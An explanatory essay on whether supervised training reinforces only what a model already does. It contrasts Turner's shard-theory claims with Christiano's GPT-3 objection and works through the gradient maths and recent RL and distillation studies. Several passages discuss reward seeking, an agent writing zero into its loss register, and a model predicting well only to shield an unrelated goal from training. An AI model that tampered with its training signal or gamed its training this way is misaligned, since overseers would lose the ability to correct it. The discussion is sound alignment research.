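# Does supervised training reinforce only what a model has already done?

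## The 2022 argument and the objection from GPT-3

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Its developers train it by running it on a very large number of examples and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it does better on them. AI safety researchers want to know what training can produce in a model besides skill, and especially whether it can produce goals. In 2022, the researcher Alex Turner argued that training by reward strengthens only the behaviour and thinking that occurred, so a model will not acquire a goal that never played any part in them. But language models learn mostly from text that already contains the right answer, and researchers disagree about whether the argument also applies to that kind of training.

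### Loss, gradients and reward

The model's internal numbers are called parameters. Part of the dispute is about GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which has 175 billion parameters. The program converts the text into numbers, combines them with the parameters through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next token. A new model's parameters are random, so it produces gibberish.

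To improve a model, developers need a measure of its error, called the loss. For language models this is nearly always the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. If the next token is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of one half, the loss on that token is about 0.69. At a probability of one in a hundred the loss is about 4.6, and at a probability of one it is zero. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. Moving every parameter a small step in the direction opposite to its entry therefore slightly reduces the loss on that example. Training repeats this step over many batches of text, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

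Pretraining applies the procedure to an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The model predicts each token from the true text before it, not from its own earlier guesses, which is called teacher forcing. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had people write demonstrations of how a helpful model should respond, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Pretraining and this kind of fine-tuning are both supervised learning because the correct token comes from the data, regardless of what the model would have produced.

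In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and a grader (a person, another model or an automatic test) gives it a number, called the reward, so no correct token is needed. Policy gradient methods, the usual choice for language models, raise or lower the probability of the output that the model itself sampled, in proportion to its reward. The "policy" is whatever turns situations into actions, in this case the network. Reinforcement learning normally comes after pretraining, as part of post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, efforts to improve AI are concentrating more and more on that stage.

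The word "reward" misleadingly suggests a treat. Sam Ringer's *Models don't get reward* (2022) compares reinforcement learning to dog breeding. A breeder tells a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from the ones that do and kills the rest. After enough generations, this produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog was ever given a treat. In the ordinary set-up, reward and loss are both used to calculate changes to the network's parameters, but neither is given to the network as an input.

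### Turner's trash-collecting robot

Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, built his argument on this point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He disputed an assumption he found in textbooks and among safety researchers, that a sufficiently clever agent trained by reinforcement learning will end up pursuing reward. By a "reward optimizer" he meant an agent that collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. This definition concerns what the agent chooses, so the agent need not contain any explicit representation of reward.

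Turner's main example is a robot that a human trains by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a trash can. Each press triggers credit assignment, which turns feedback on an outcome into changes to the parts of the system that produced it. While the robot was putting the trash away, its network was presumably processing the trash, the can and the movements of its arm, so the update strengthens rules of roughly the form "if trash is in the middle of the visual field, grab it". Later the robot becomes clever enough to work out that the button causes these updates, and it considers pressing the button itself. Turner asks what would motivate it to do so, since its decisions come from routines that earlier presses strengthened, and those routines are about trash. The robot can predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more often in future, but this prediction gives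 it no reason to press. Turner proposed replacing the term "reward" with "cognition-updater", partly because few people would assume that a machine must want its cognition-updater.

He did not claim that a desire for reward is impossible. In another example, a person eats pizza with friends, and the pleasure strengthens the thoughts that led up to the meal. Those thoughts may have been about the friends and the way to the restaurant, but if the person was thinking how rewarding the pizza would be, the pleasure strengthens that thought and the person moves a little closer to caring about reward as such. The most direct way to come to want reward is therefore to have already made decisions for its sake. An unexplored motive, meaning a goal or preference that has never influenced the model's own outputs during training, cannot be strengthened in this way.

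In his essay, Turner rejects the inference that training will produce agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get high reward. By the same reasoning, evolution would have produced creatures that pursue genetic fitness, since it selected for genetic fitness, and it did not. He also pointed out that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent receives reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching the goal and reaching red things exactly as much as it favours getting reward. Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms arrive at the policy with the most reward, but they require the agent to keep trying every action, and a real agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself. An agent that can foresee how pressing the button would change its aims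 also has a reason to avoid pressing it, much as people avoid addictive drugs.

These arguments have a limited scope. Turner added a note in September 2023 saying that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy from the outcomes of its actions without a learned model of the world to plan with. He had also written in the original essay that he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. This omission is important because a pretrained model has read about rewards and graders before it receives its first reward, as Turner acknowledged in 2025.

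*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in how the two copies then wrote code measured how far the model followed the grader. This measure trended upward over the run, while the model's preferences among the other authorities stayed comparatively flat and near zero. The measure does not separate a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else, so the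 result does not establish the intrinsic desire that Turner doubted. It is also compatible with his mechanism, provided that pretraining had already supplied some thoughts about graders for the rewards to strengthen.

The 2022 essay was an early part of shard theory, a research programme that Turner developed with Quintin Pope. A shard is a piece of decision-making that past reinforcement built and that is active in some contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward centre, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as the decision to tell a joke or meet the friend. Over time, the person acquires an influence on their decisions that switches on around friends. In this theory, an agent's values are a collection of such influences, which can be predicted from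 what the agent was doing and thinking when the reinforcement arrived. Turner has since written that he is "less wedded" to forecasting AI behaviour in this way, since he now expects the most important systems to be language models with tools attached, which he does not think of as agents in themselves.

Shard theorists expected their ideas to apply to supervised learning. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview of the programme, classes supervised learning as the special case of reinforcement learning in which a model's outputs have no effect on what it observes next. This classification is reasonable, but it leaves out the difference that matters most here, which is whether the model or the data determines the output that the update makes more probable. Turner argues in his essay that trained agents will not primarily value reward, and that reward is a tool for shaping the network,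 not a statement of what is good. He extends only the second claim to loss, saying that "a similar lesson" holds. He does not discuss whether a model trained on a loss might come to want low loss.

### Christiano's objection

The best-known challenge came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who co-wrote the OpenAI fine-tuning paper, in a comment under the essay. He took Turner to be saying that gradient descent is greedy and local, so it will never find a policy that depends on thinking about reward if the agent is not already doing so. He applied the same reasoning to GPT-3, which at some stage of its training must have tracked statistical associations between words without using their meanings. Christiano asked how gradient descent would ever have found the behaviour of starting to think about meanings if updates can strengthen only the thinking that is already going on, and he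 was surprised that Turner was not surprised by it.

Christiano also argued that an agent with a good understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, because reward and task completion differ unless someone takes extraordinary care to make the reward perfect. He considered a model's lower loss a strong reason in itself to expect gradient descent to find that model over another. He also doubted that exploration was the obstacle. If reward and task completion already differ in the course of intended behaviour, the difference can affect training without the agent first finding a hidden button. The remaining question is whether SGD can make the improvement. Christiano thought this depended on how well SGD works on supervised problems, so he saw the supervised case as the place to test Turner's argument.

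Turner replied that he had never meant that credit assignment only reshuffles existing thoughts. He noted that SGD produces working image classifiers from random parameters, although each refinement is local and depends on the current parameters. He gave the example of an agent in a maze that earns reward by turning right when the exit is to the right, and whose updates discourage turning right into a wall. The agent has to develop some way of telling exits from walls. He saw no comparable pressure on it to compute the value held in the part of the computer's memory where the reward is stored.

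Turner wrote of GPT-3 that the supervised case seemed "way different", because supervised learning provides "exact gradients towards the desired output" and reinforcement learning does not. For each token of the training text, the gradient shows how to change the model to make that token more probable, even if the model would not have produced it in a million attempts. A commenter on Ringer's essay drew the same contrast, suggesting that exact gradients make the result of supervised training depend little on the path it takes, while the result of reinforcement learning depends heavily on its path. But Turner added that Christiano could just as well have complained that he did not see why reinforcement learning ever teaches a policy anything.

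The two parts of this answer support different conclusions about the premise that training strengthens only what already happened. If exact gradients explain how GPT-3 acquired a new kind of thinking, then supervised learning is an exception to the premise. But reinforcement learning can also start from random parameters and build new abilities, so exactness cannot be the whole explanation, and the premise needs loosening for both kinds of training. In the first version of his essay, Turner wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as untrue in general and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In the comment thread he named Christiano's GPT-3 example as the sort of reason that had changed his mind.

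### What counts as having happened

The premise can be read in two ways, which is part of the trouble. The behavioural reading is that training can strengthen only outputs that the model sampled. The computational reading is that updates only adjust computation that was present, or nearly present, when the model processed the example.

Suppose a text continues with a word to which the model gave a one-in-a-million chance. In reinforcement learning, the model would almost never produce that word, so it would almost never be rewarded for it. In supervised learning, the word is the target, and the update immediately makes it more probable. On the behavioural reading, the premise is therefore false of supervised training, and everyone in the debate can accept this. The computational reading is harder to dismiss, because the update still depends on how the network processed that text, and what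 each parameter can contribute depends on what the others were doing at the time.

Turner drew on both readings. His points about exploration, and about agents that stay away from the button, concern outputs. But in a footnote to the essay, he explained "reward reinforces existing thoughts" as a claim about how updates depend on the network's existing weights. His example was an animal that already runs from wolves. After one fright from a bear, it can easily learn to run from large furry animals in general, because the new habit uses concepts it already has. This is the computational reading, and what it claims depends mostly on how "nearly" is interpreted. Without that word, GPT-3 is a counterexample to the premise, as is any other network that started from random numbers. If "nearly" is interpreted loosely enough, the premise rules nothing out. The premise is useful only if there is a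 limit to how far a series of small steps can take a network beyond what it already computes, and if some motives lie past that limit.

"Wanting low loss" is also ambiguous. In another essay, from October 2022, Turner distinguished four things people mean when they talk about loss: the calculation a computer physically performs during training, the mathematical function behind that calculation, a goal the loss function supposedly represents, and an agent that cares about achieving low loss. He advised against describing loss functions as representing goals. He also asked anyone who speaks of an agent that cares about loss to say exactly what it cares about, since at least two different desires fit the description. The agent might want a low number in the loss register, the place in memory that holds the recorded loss. Or it might want its predictions to match what comes next, weighing one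 error against another as the cross-entropy loss does.

The two desires would look the same in training, but they would lead to different behavior once the agent could tamper with the register. An agent that cared about the register would be content to write a zero into it and predict nonsense from then on, while an agent that cared about accurate prediction would gain nothing by doing so. A model can also have a very low loss without having either desire. The register is the closest counterpart to the robot's button, because the recorded number lies outside the network and is not part of the text the network processes. Accurate prediction is much closer to what the network already does, which makes a desire for it harder to classify. That desire could be a small step from the existing computation, or it could be an addition that a good predictor doesn't need.

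There are three positions on how supervised learning affects Turner's argument. The first is that it weakens the argument, because a gradient that points directly to the correct token can build behaviour, and perhaps motives, that the model would never have found by itself. The second is that the argument still holds, because even an exact gradient can only change the computation that the network was running, or close to running, on the example. The third is that supervised learning strengthens the argument, because correcting the model directly toward the right token makes a desire for low loss even less likely to form than a desire for reward is under reinforcement learning.

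## What the two kinds of gradient compute

Turner's reply to Christiano relied on the "exact gradients" of supervised learning. These are easiest to compare with policy gradients at the network's last layer, where the model turns its processing of the text into a probability for each token. The two gradients have almost the same form there, but they differ in the source of the token that becomes more probable, the weight the update gives that token, and the amount of noise in the update.

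### The push on each token's score

The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a number called a logit, or score. To get probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, an operation called softmax. If z_j is the score of token j and p_j is its probability, then

p_j = e^(z_j) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

where the sum runs over all tokens k. The logarithm of the probability of the correct token, c, is therefore

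log p_c = z_c − log Σ_k e^(z_k)

A slight increase in the score of token j changes the first term only if j is the correct token, and then at a rate of 1. It changes the second term at a rate of e^(z_j) / Σ_k e^(z_k), which is p_j again. The log-probability of the correct token therefore changes at the rate

y_j − p_j

where y_j is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. The cross-entropy loss is minus this log-probability, so a step that reduces the loss pushes each score in proportion to y_j − p_j. The correct token's score rises by the amount its probability fell short of 1, and every other token's score falls by that token's own probability. These pushes always add up to zero, as Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, points out.

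In reinforcement learning, the policy gradient is the gradient that supervised training would compute if the sampled token were the correct one, multiplied by the reward. The Stanford CS 224R lecture *Policy Gradients* describes it as "Imitation gradient, but weighted by reward", and programmers usually implement it as a weighted cross-entropy loss.

The expected push on token j is an average over everything the model might have sampled. With probability p_j the model samples j itself, which contributes p_j r_j, where r_j is the reward for that token. Every sample, whichever token it is, also lowers j's score by p_j times the reward received. On average this comes to p_j V, where V is the average reward. The expected push is therefore

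p_j r_j − p_j V = p_j (r_j − V)

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves the same identity. Because of the factor p_j at the front, reinforcement learning gives an improbable token almost no push on average, however good the token is, whereas supervised training pushes a target token harder the less probable it was.

### An example with three tokens

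Suppose a model gives the tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001. C is correct and earns a reward of 1, while A and B earn 0. The average reward V is then 0.0001.

| Token | Probability | Supervised push | Expected policy-gradient push | Policy-gradient push if the model samples C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.00009 | −0.9 |
| B | 0.0999 | −0.0999 | −0.00001 | −0.0999 |
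| C | 0.0001 | +0.9999 | +0.0001 | +0.9999 |

For every token, the expected policy-gradient push is the supervised push multiplied by 0.0001, the probability of C, so the expected policy-gradient update points in the same direction as the supervised update.

This average is taken over many samples. In 9,999 out of 10,000, the model picks A or B, gets no reward and does not change. In the remaining one, it picks C, gets the reward and receives the same update that a supervised demonstration of C would give. With reinforcement learning, the model therefore has to pick C by chance before it can learn from it.

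This makes the policy gradient very noisy. There is a 37% chance that 10,000 samples will not include C, and the push on C's score has a standard deviation about 100 times its mean. Trainers reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward. Stanford CS 224R notes that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so it doesn't make the model find C sooner.

The two signals also differ in how much information they carry. Learning that the next token is C gives this model 13.3 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 10,000. Learning the reward for one sample gives it about 0.0015 bits on average, because the reward is nearly always zero, as the model would have predicted. For real training, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a token of pretraining text gives a model at most 16 bits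 early on and about 3 bits for most of the run. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt at a hard reasoning problem can take more than 10,000 tokens. These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and the essay acknowledges that one bit about whether a task succeeded may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a careless internet comment.

### Twenty tokens in a row

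A language model usually gets its reward only after a complete answer. Suppose the answer has twenty tokens, each is a choice like the one above, and the model is rewarded only if all twenty are right. The model produces this answer with probability 0.0001 to the twentieth power, or 10^−80, so no feasible number of samples will include it. The expected policy gradient still points in the right direction, but in practice every update is zero.

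Supervised training avoids this problem through teacher forcing, which gives all twenty correct tokens a push of 0.9999 in the very first step.

The chance of a fully correct answer also falls quickly when the odds for each token are less extreme. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.5 will get all twenty right about once in a million attempts, and one that gives each a probability of 0.9 will succeed about once in eight. Reinforcement learning on long answers therefore depends on earlier training having made good answers reasonably likely. Rewards for partial progress also help, since a grader that rewarded the first correct token by itself would bring the odds of some reward back to one in 10,000.

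### Both gradients reach every parameter

To turn pushes on scores into changes to parameters, both kinds of training use backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers. For any parameter w,

change in w ∝ Σ_j (push on score j) × (rate at which w affects score j)

The second factor depends on the network and what it was computing for that text, so it is the same whether the pushes come from a target or a reward. Even one reward for one sampled token therefore generally adjusts every parameter that influenced the scores, in every layer. Both gradients are dense in this sense, so the advantage of supervised learning can't be that it changes parts of the network that rewards don't.

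*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compares published models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. These figures are compatible with the formula above because they measure the net change over a whole training run, while the formula describes a single gradient. Computers store parameters with limited precision and can round away very small changes, so a parameter can have a nonzero gradient at every step and still finish the run with the same value.

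### Supervised learning as a reward of 1/p

Because the two gradients have the same form, one can be rewritten as the other. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this for supervised fine-tuning. In its hypothetical setup, the model samples its own answers and the grader rewards only an exact match with the demonstration. A match appears with probability p and earns a reward of 1/p, so the two factors cancel and the average update is exactly the supervised gradient. In the three-token example, the model would sample C once in 10,000 attempts and get a reward of 10,000, so the average push on C's score would be 0.9999.

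This gives some mathematical support to David Udell's classification of supervised learning as a special case of reinforcement learning. However, the equivalence holds only on average, and nobody trains a model this way. Supervised training can skip the sampling because the right token is known in advance.

Wu and colleagues considered the 1/p reward a defect because it produces very large updates for unlikely tokens and encourages the model to memorise individual demonstrations. They removed it by multiplying the loss on each token by that token's probability, a method they called dynamic fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, on 100,000 worked solutions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.92% to 18.01%, while dynamic fine-tuning raised it to 31.58%.

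But in the three-token example, this correction would shrink the push on C from 0.9999 to 0.0001, the same as the expected policy-gradient push. The method loses most of the ability to teach tokens that the model gives very low probability. It probably works well in mathematics because the model already gave reasonable probabilities to most of the tokens it needed.

Dynamic fine-tuning did worse when the model had to learn facts. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions. Its average accuracy on medical benchmarks was 31.38% before training, 33.37% after ordinary fine-tuning and 29.19% after dynamic fine-tuning. They attributed the poor result to the model drifting from its starting point, and accuracy reached 42.03% when they added a penalty for drifting. The low weight on improbable tokens therefore can't be the only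 cause.

### How much of the gap is weighting

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the 1/p weight separately from the question of who chooses the token. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the probability of success, p. Cross-entropy training maximises log p, whose gradient is 1/p times the gradient of p. The logarithm can also be written as an infinite sum:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

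Here (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term. The paper's method, MaxRL, uses as many terms as the model has attempts at each problem. It does this by averaging the updates over the successful attempts instead of all attempts.

A popular method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) falls in between. It samples a group of answers to the same question and measures how many standard deviations each reward lies above or below the group's average. The table gives the weight each method puts on the gradient of p for a problem the model solves half the time and for one it solves once in 10,000 attempts.

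| Method | Weight | p = 0.5 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 2 | 100 |
| MaxRL, 128 attempts | (1 − (1 − p)^128)/p | 2 | 127 |
| Cross-entropy | 1/p | 2 | 10,000 |

The researchers tested the effect on image classification, where they could train the same kind of network on the same images in either way. One version learned from the correct labels through cross-entropy. Others guessed labels and got a reward of 1 for each correct guess. Ordinary policy-gradient training made almost no progress from its low initial success rate, even with very many guesses per image. MaxRL, which also learned from guesses, came close to cross-entropy when it had enough of them.

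Much of the difference between supervised and reinforcement learning in this experiment was therefore due to weighting, which can be fixed by changing one line of code. But MaxRL makes no update when every attempt fails. Before a similar experiment with mazes, the researchers gave the network some supervised training so that it would sometimes succeed.

### Tokens that the model did not sample

The behavioural reading of the premise is slightly too strict even for reinforcement learning, because an update can raise the probability of a token the model hasn't sampled. If the model in the three-token example samples A and receives a reward of −1, A's score falls by 0.1, B's rises by 0.0999 and C's rises by 0.0001. With a step size of 1, softmax then raises B's probability from 0.0999 to about 0.119 and C's from 0.0001 to about 0.000108. Nearly all the probability that A loses goes to B, so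 penalising the most likely token mostly raises the probability of the second most likely token.

Supervised updates have similar side effects. One step of the same size towards C raises C's probability from 0.0001 to about 0.0006, but it also doubles B's to 0.198, because B's score falls much less than A's. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) states that rewarding one token lowers the probability of all the others. It does lower their scores, but a token's probability can rise even when its score falls, as B's does here.

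The probabilities of unsampled tokens can also change through updates on other texts, because the same parameters produce the scores for every text. If a model earns rewards for using a method on easy problems, it may become more likely to use that method on a hard problem it has never solved. All improvement on test questions happens this way, since the model does not train on them.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation compared

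The factor p_j suggests that reinforcement learning should mostly make a model better at things it could already do occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models trained with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. The paper measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If pass@1 is low but pass@256 is high, the model can produce the right answers but rarely does.

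They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and measured both numbers on the training problems:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On the training problems, the model became four times as likely to succeed at the first attempt, while the range of problems it could solve at all shrank slightly. On held-out problems from the same collection, the share solved at the first attempt (pass@1) rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, and the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Another version of the model, also trained with GRPO, could solve 19 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, while the base model could solve those 19 and four more.

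Some of the base model's successes could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one of its correct answers came with valid reasoning.

Distillation, in which a model trains on worked solutions written by a stronger model, had a different effect. It is supervised learning with the stronger model choosing the tokens. A distilled DeepSeek model scored well above its base model at every value of k, so it could solve problems the base model could not. Yue and colleagues say this is because reinforcement learning samples solutions the model is already likely to produce, while a stronger model can introduce others.

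The two formulas predict this result, but the comparison is not a controlled test of them. The distilled model was trained with a different kind of gradient, but it also had access to a stronger model's knowledge. The reinforcement learning run in the table was also short, and the largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters.

Later work supports the finding for short training runs but qualifies it for longer ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 grade-school problems that a small model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, and 23.5% of its single attempts succeeded, so these answers were far more probable than token C. But when the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% with format errors ignored,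 and they counted this as a real gain in reasoning.

Yao and colleagues suggest why longer training might matter. Suppose that in the three-token example B earns a reward of 0.5. The expected push on B is then more than 470 times the push on C, so the model first learns to give B, the mediocre answer. As B's probability approaches 1, the pushes on it shrink. If the model then samples C, the reward is well above average, so C's probability starts to rise and B's starts to fall. This requires the model to still sample C occasionally, which early training can make less likely.

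The choice of problems matters too. In the controlled experiments in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's level only when pretraining had left room for improvement on the task and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, takes much the same view of the debate. The weighting may also explain part of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found. When the MaxRL researchers trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics, their method improved pass@k over the base model in seven of eight comparisons, while GRPO reduced it at large k.

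### Adding a teacher where every attempt fails

If every answer in a GRPO group fails, every reward equals the group's average of zero, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. This would happen almost every time with token C, since 99.92% of groups of eight samples would not include it. Two methods from 2026 add supervised learning when this happens.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first gave a model up to 256 attempts at each training problem. They chose ten problems that it solved only after many attempts and ten that it failed to solve. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to these twenty, applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole procedure twice. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while this method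 raised it by 9.8 points. Of 538 test problems that the base models had failed to solve in 256 attempts, 226 became solvable.

The method also changes which problems the model practises on, so the teacher's solutions may not account for all of the improvement. Ordinary reinforcement learning also sometimes went beyond what the base model could do. On a 2025 mathematics competition, it raised the pass@256 of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the new method did. The competition had only 30 problems, but the increase is still equivalent to about seven of them.

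*Distill Where You Fail* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher only on problems where all of the model's attempts had failed. The researchers first scored each token of the failed answers by how likely the teacher was to write it. This gives feedback on every token, but the tokens still come from the model, and the teacher gave most of them a low probability. The updates therefore mainly discouraged what the model had written without showing it what to write instead, so the researchers added ordinary supervised training on the teacher's correct solutions. Compared with GRPO alone, the full method raised the average accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 51.57% to 55.39% in mathematics and from 60.03% to 67.11% in programming. The gain in mathematics was smaller for an older 3-billion-parameter model, from 27.41% to 28.66%.

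## The view that supervised training escapes the premise

Turner's argument relies heavily on what an agent chooses to try, since an agent that avoids the reward button never receives the updates that would make it want to press the button. In his exchange with Christiano, he accepted that an agent would come to want reward if something forced it to seize its own reward signal. He wrote that his claim was therefore mostly about exploration and about agents that interfere with their own training.

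Supervised training removes that support, because developers choose every example and the model's outputs cannot change which one comes next. Anyone applying Turner's argument to supervised training must therefore argue that gradient descent cannot build certain things even from examples the model cannot avoid.

### Christiano's selection argument

Christiano thought that if one of two possible models has a lower loss, that is a strong initial reason to expect training to produce it, because every update moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss. He thought the same reasoning applied to small fragments of a model's decision-making. He granted that this is not a theorem and that gradient descent will not find the best possible network. But he thought that anyone who expects gradient descent to miss a particular improvement should explain what would prevent it from finding that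 improvement.

In a later comment to Turner, Christiano gave two more reasons to pay attention to the loss. First, given enough time, SGD corrects behaviour that causes a high loss, so researchers can concentrate on bad behaviour that does not, and on failures that would be catastrophic before SGD could correct them. Second, a model with a low loss on a wide range of training examples will probably have a low loss on new ones. He suggested predicting what GPT-3 would write by working out the best guess about the next token that a system with its knowledge and reasoning ability could make. In his experience this worked pretty well, but it would work equally well whether the network wants to predict accurately or simply does so.

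In the same comment, Christiano called it plausible that SGD would find a system that reasons explicitly about how to get a low loss. He probably meant getting a low loss through accurate prediction, since he also wrote that the physical record of the loss has no special significance when a model learns by imitation. A model could also reason about the loss without wanting it to be low. For example, a model with some unrelated goal might work out that predicting well would protect that goal from further training.

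Christiano uses "plausible" in a special sense here. He was explaining the search by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group he founded, for training strategies that leave no plausible story in which the resulting AI tries to kill people. His essay *My research methodology* describes alternating between proposing an algorithm and looking for a story about how it fails. A story is plausible if its details can be filled in without contradicting anything he knows about the world. Extreme toy cases count because the algorithm is supposed to work in those too, and he considers a very wide range of failures because nobody knows what future AI will look like. He put the chance of finding a strategy that passes this test at 25–50%.

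A story can meet this standard and still be unlikely, so Christiano's remark means only that ARC could not rule out a model that reasons about its loss. He also called it plausible that SGD would find a system that nobody could describe as pursuing goals at all.

### How one gradient step creates a feature

Turner replied that a lower loss may explain why gradient descent should arrive at a model, but not what causes each step along the way. Researchers have worked out these causes for features in simple networks. A feature is something a network computes from its input that later layers can use.

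Suppose the input is two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the correct output is always the first number. The network has two units, A and B. Each unit multiplies the two numbers by its own two weights and adds the results. The network then multiplies A's result by 0.5 and B's by −0.5, and adds these to get its output. At the start, neither unit uses the first number at all:

| | Weight on first number | Weight on second number |
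|---|---|---|
| A before | 0 | 0.4 |
| B before | 0 | 0.2 |
| Network's output before | 0 | 0.1 |
| A after one step | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| B after one step | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Network's output after one step | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The loss in this example is half the squared error, which is common in this branch of theory. A gradient step changes each weight by

step size × the unit's output weight × average of (error × input number)

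where the error is the correct output minus the network's output. Over the four possible inputs, the error times the first number averages 1, and the error times the second number averages −0.1. With a step size of 1, A's weights therefore change by 0.5 and −0.05, and B's by −0.5 and 0.05. The average squared error falls from 1.01 to about 0.25. After ten steps, the network's output is 0.999 times the first number, plus a negligible amount of the second.

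Both units now depend on the first number, which neither used before. This dependence came from the data, because the first number varies with the correct answer and the average reflects that. The network's existing output weights determined only the sign and size of each unit's change. On this evidence, an update can do more than strengthen a computation the network already performed.

Much larger networks with random starting weights behave in nearly the same way. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed two-layer networks whose units also apply a nonlinear function to their sums. They proved that the first step adds approximately the same direction to every unit's weights, scaled by that unit's output weight. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, write the result as

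new weights = old weights + c × step size × output weight × average of (correct answer × input)

where c depends on the nonlinear function. The error has become the correct answer because the network's first outputs are close to zero.

Ba and colleagues found that the step has to exceed a threshold, below which the new direction disappears among the random starting weights. Moderate steps above the threshold improved the network's features, but predictions from those features still could not beat the best linear prediction from the raw input. With much larger steps, they could beat it for certain targets.

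*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (Bhandarkar and Hanin, 2026) finds that the first training step gives every layer a component aligned with the correct answers. This component is stronger in deeper layers. Its strength in layer ℓ is proportional to ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6, so it is 14 times as strong in the third layer as in the first. But it improved predictions on new data only when the inputs varied strongly in a direction related to the answer. When the inputs varied equally in all directions, it could not beat well-tuned predictions from the untrained features.

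One step can also miss a pattern completely. Suppose the correct answer is z³ − 3z, where z is a combination of the inputs that follows a bell curve. This answer has no correlation with any single input, so the average of answer times input is close to zero, and the first gradient contains almost no information about the pattern even though training supplies every correct answer. Moniri and Hassani proved that a second step on the same examples can find the right combination if the step sizes are suitable, because the predictions after the first step already depend on the correct answers. A second step on fresh examples cannot find it.

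### From word statistics to meanings

Christiano's own example was GPT-3, a transformer trained with cross-entropy loss. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) works out the cross-entropy gradient for a single weight matrix. For each possible next token, the gradient combines the push y_j − p_j on that token's score with the vector that represents the current token. Each step therefore stores pairs of the form "after this token, expect that one" in the matrix.

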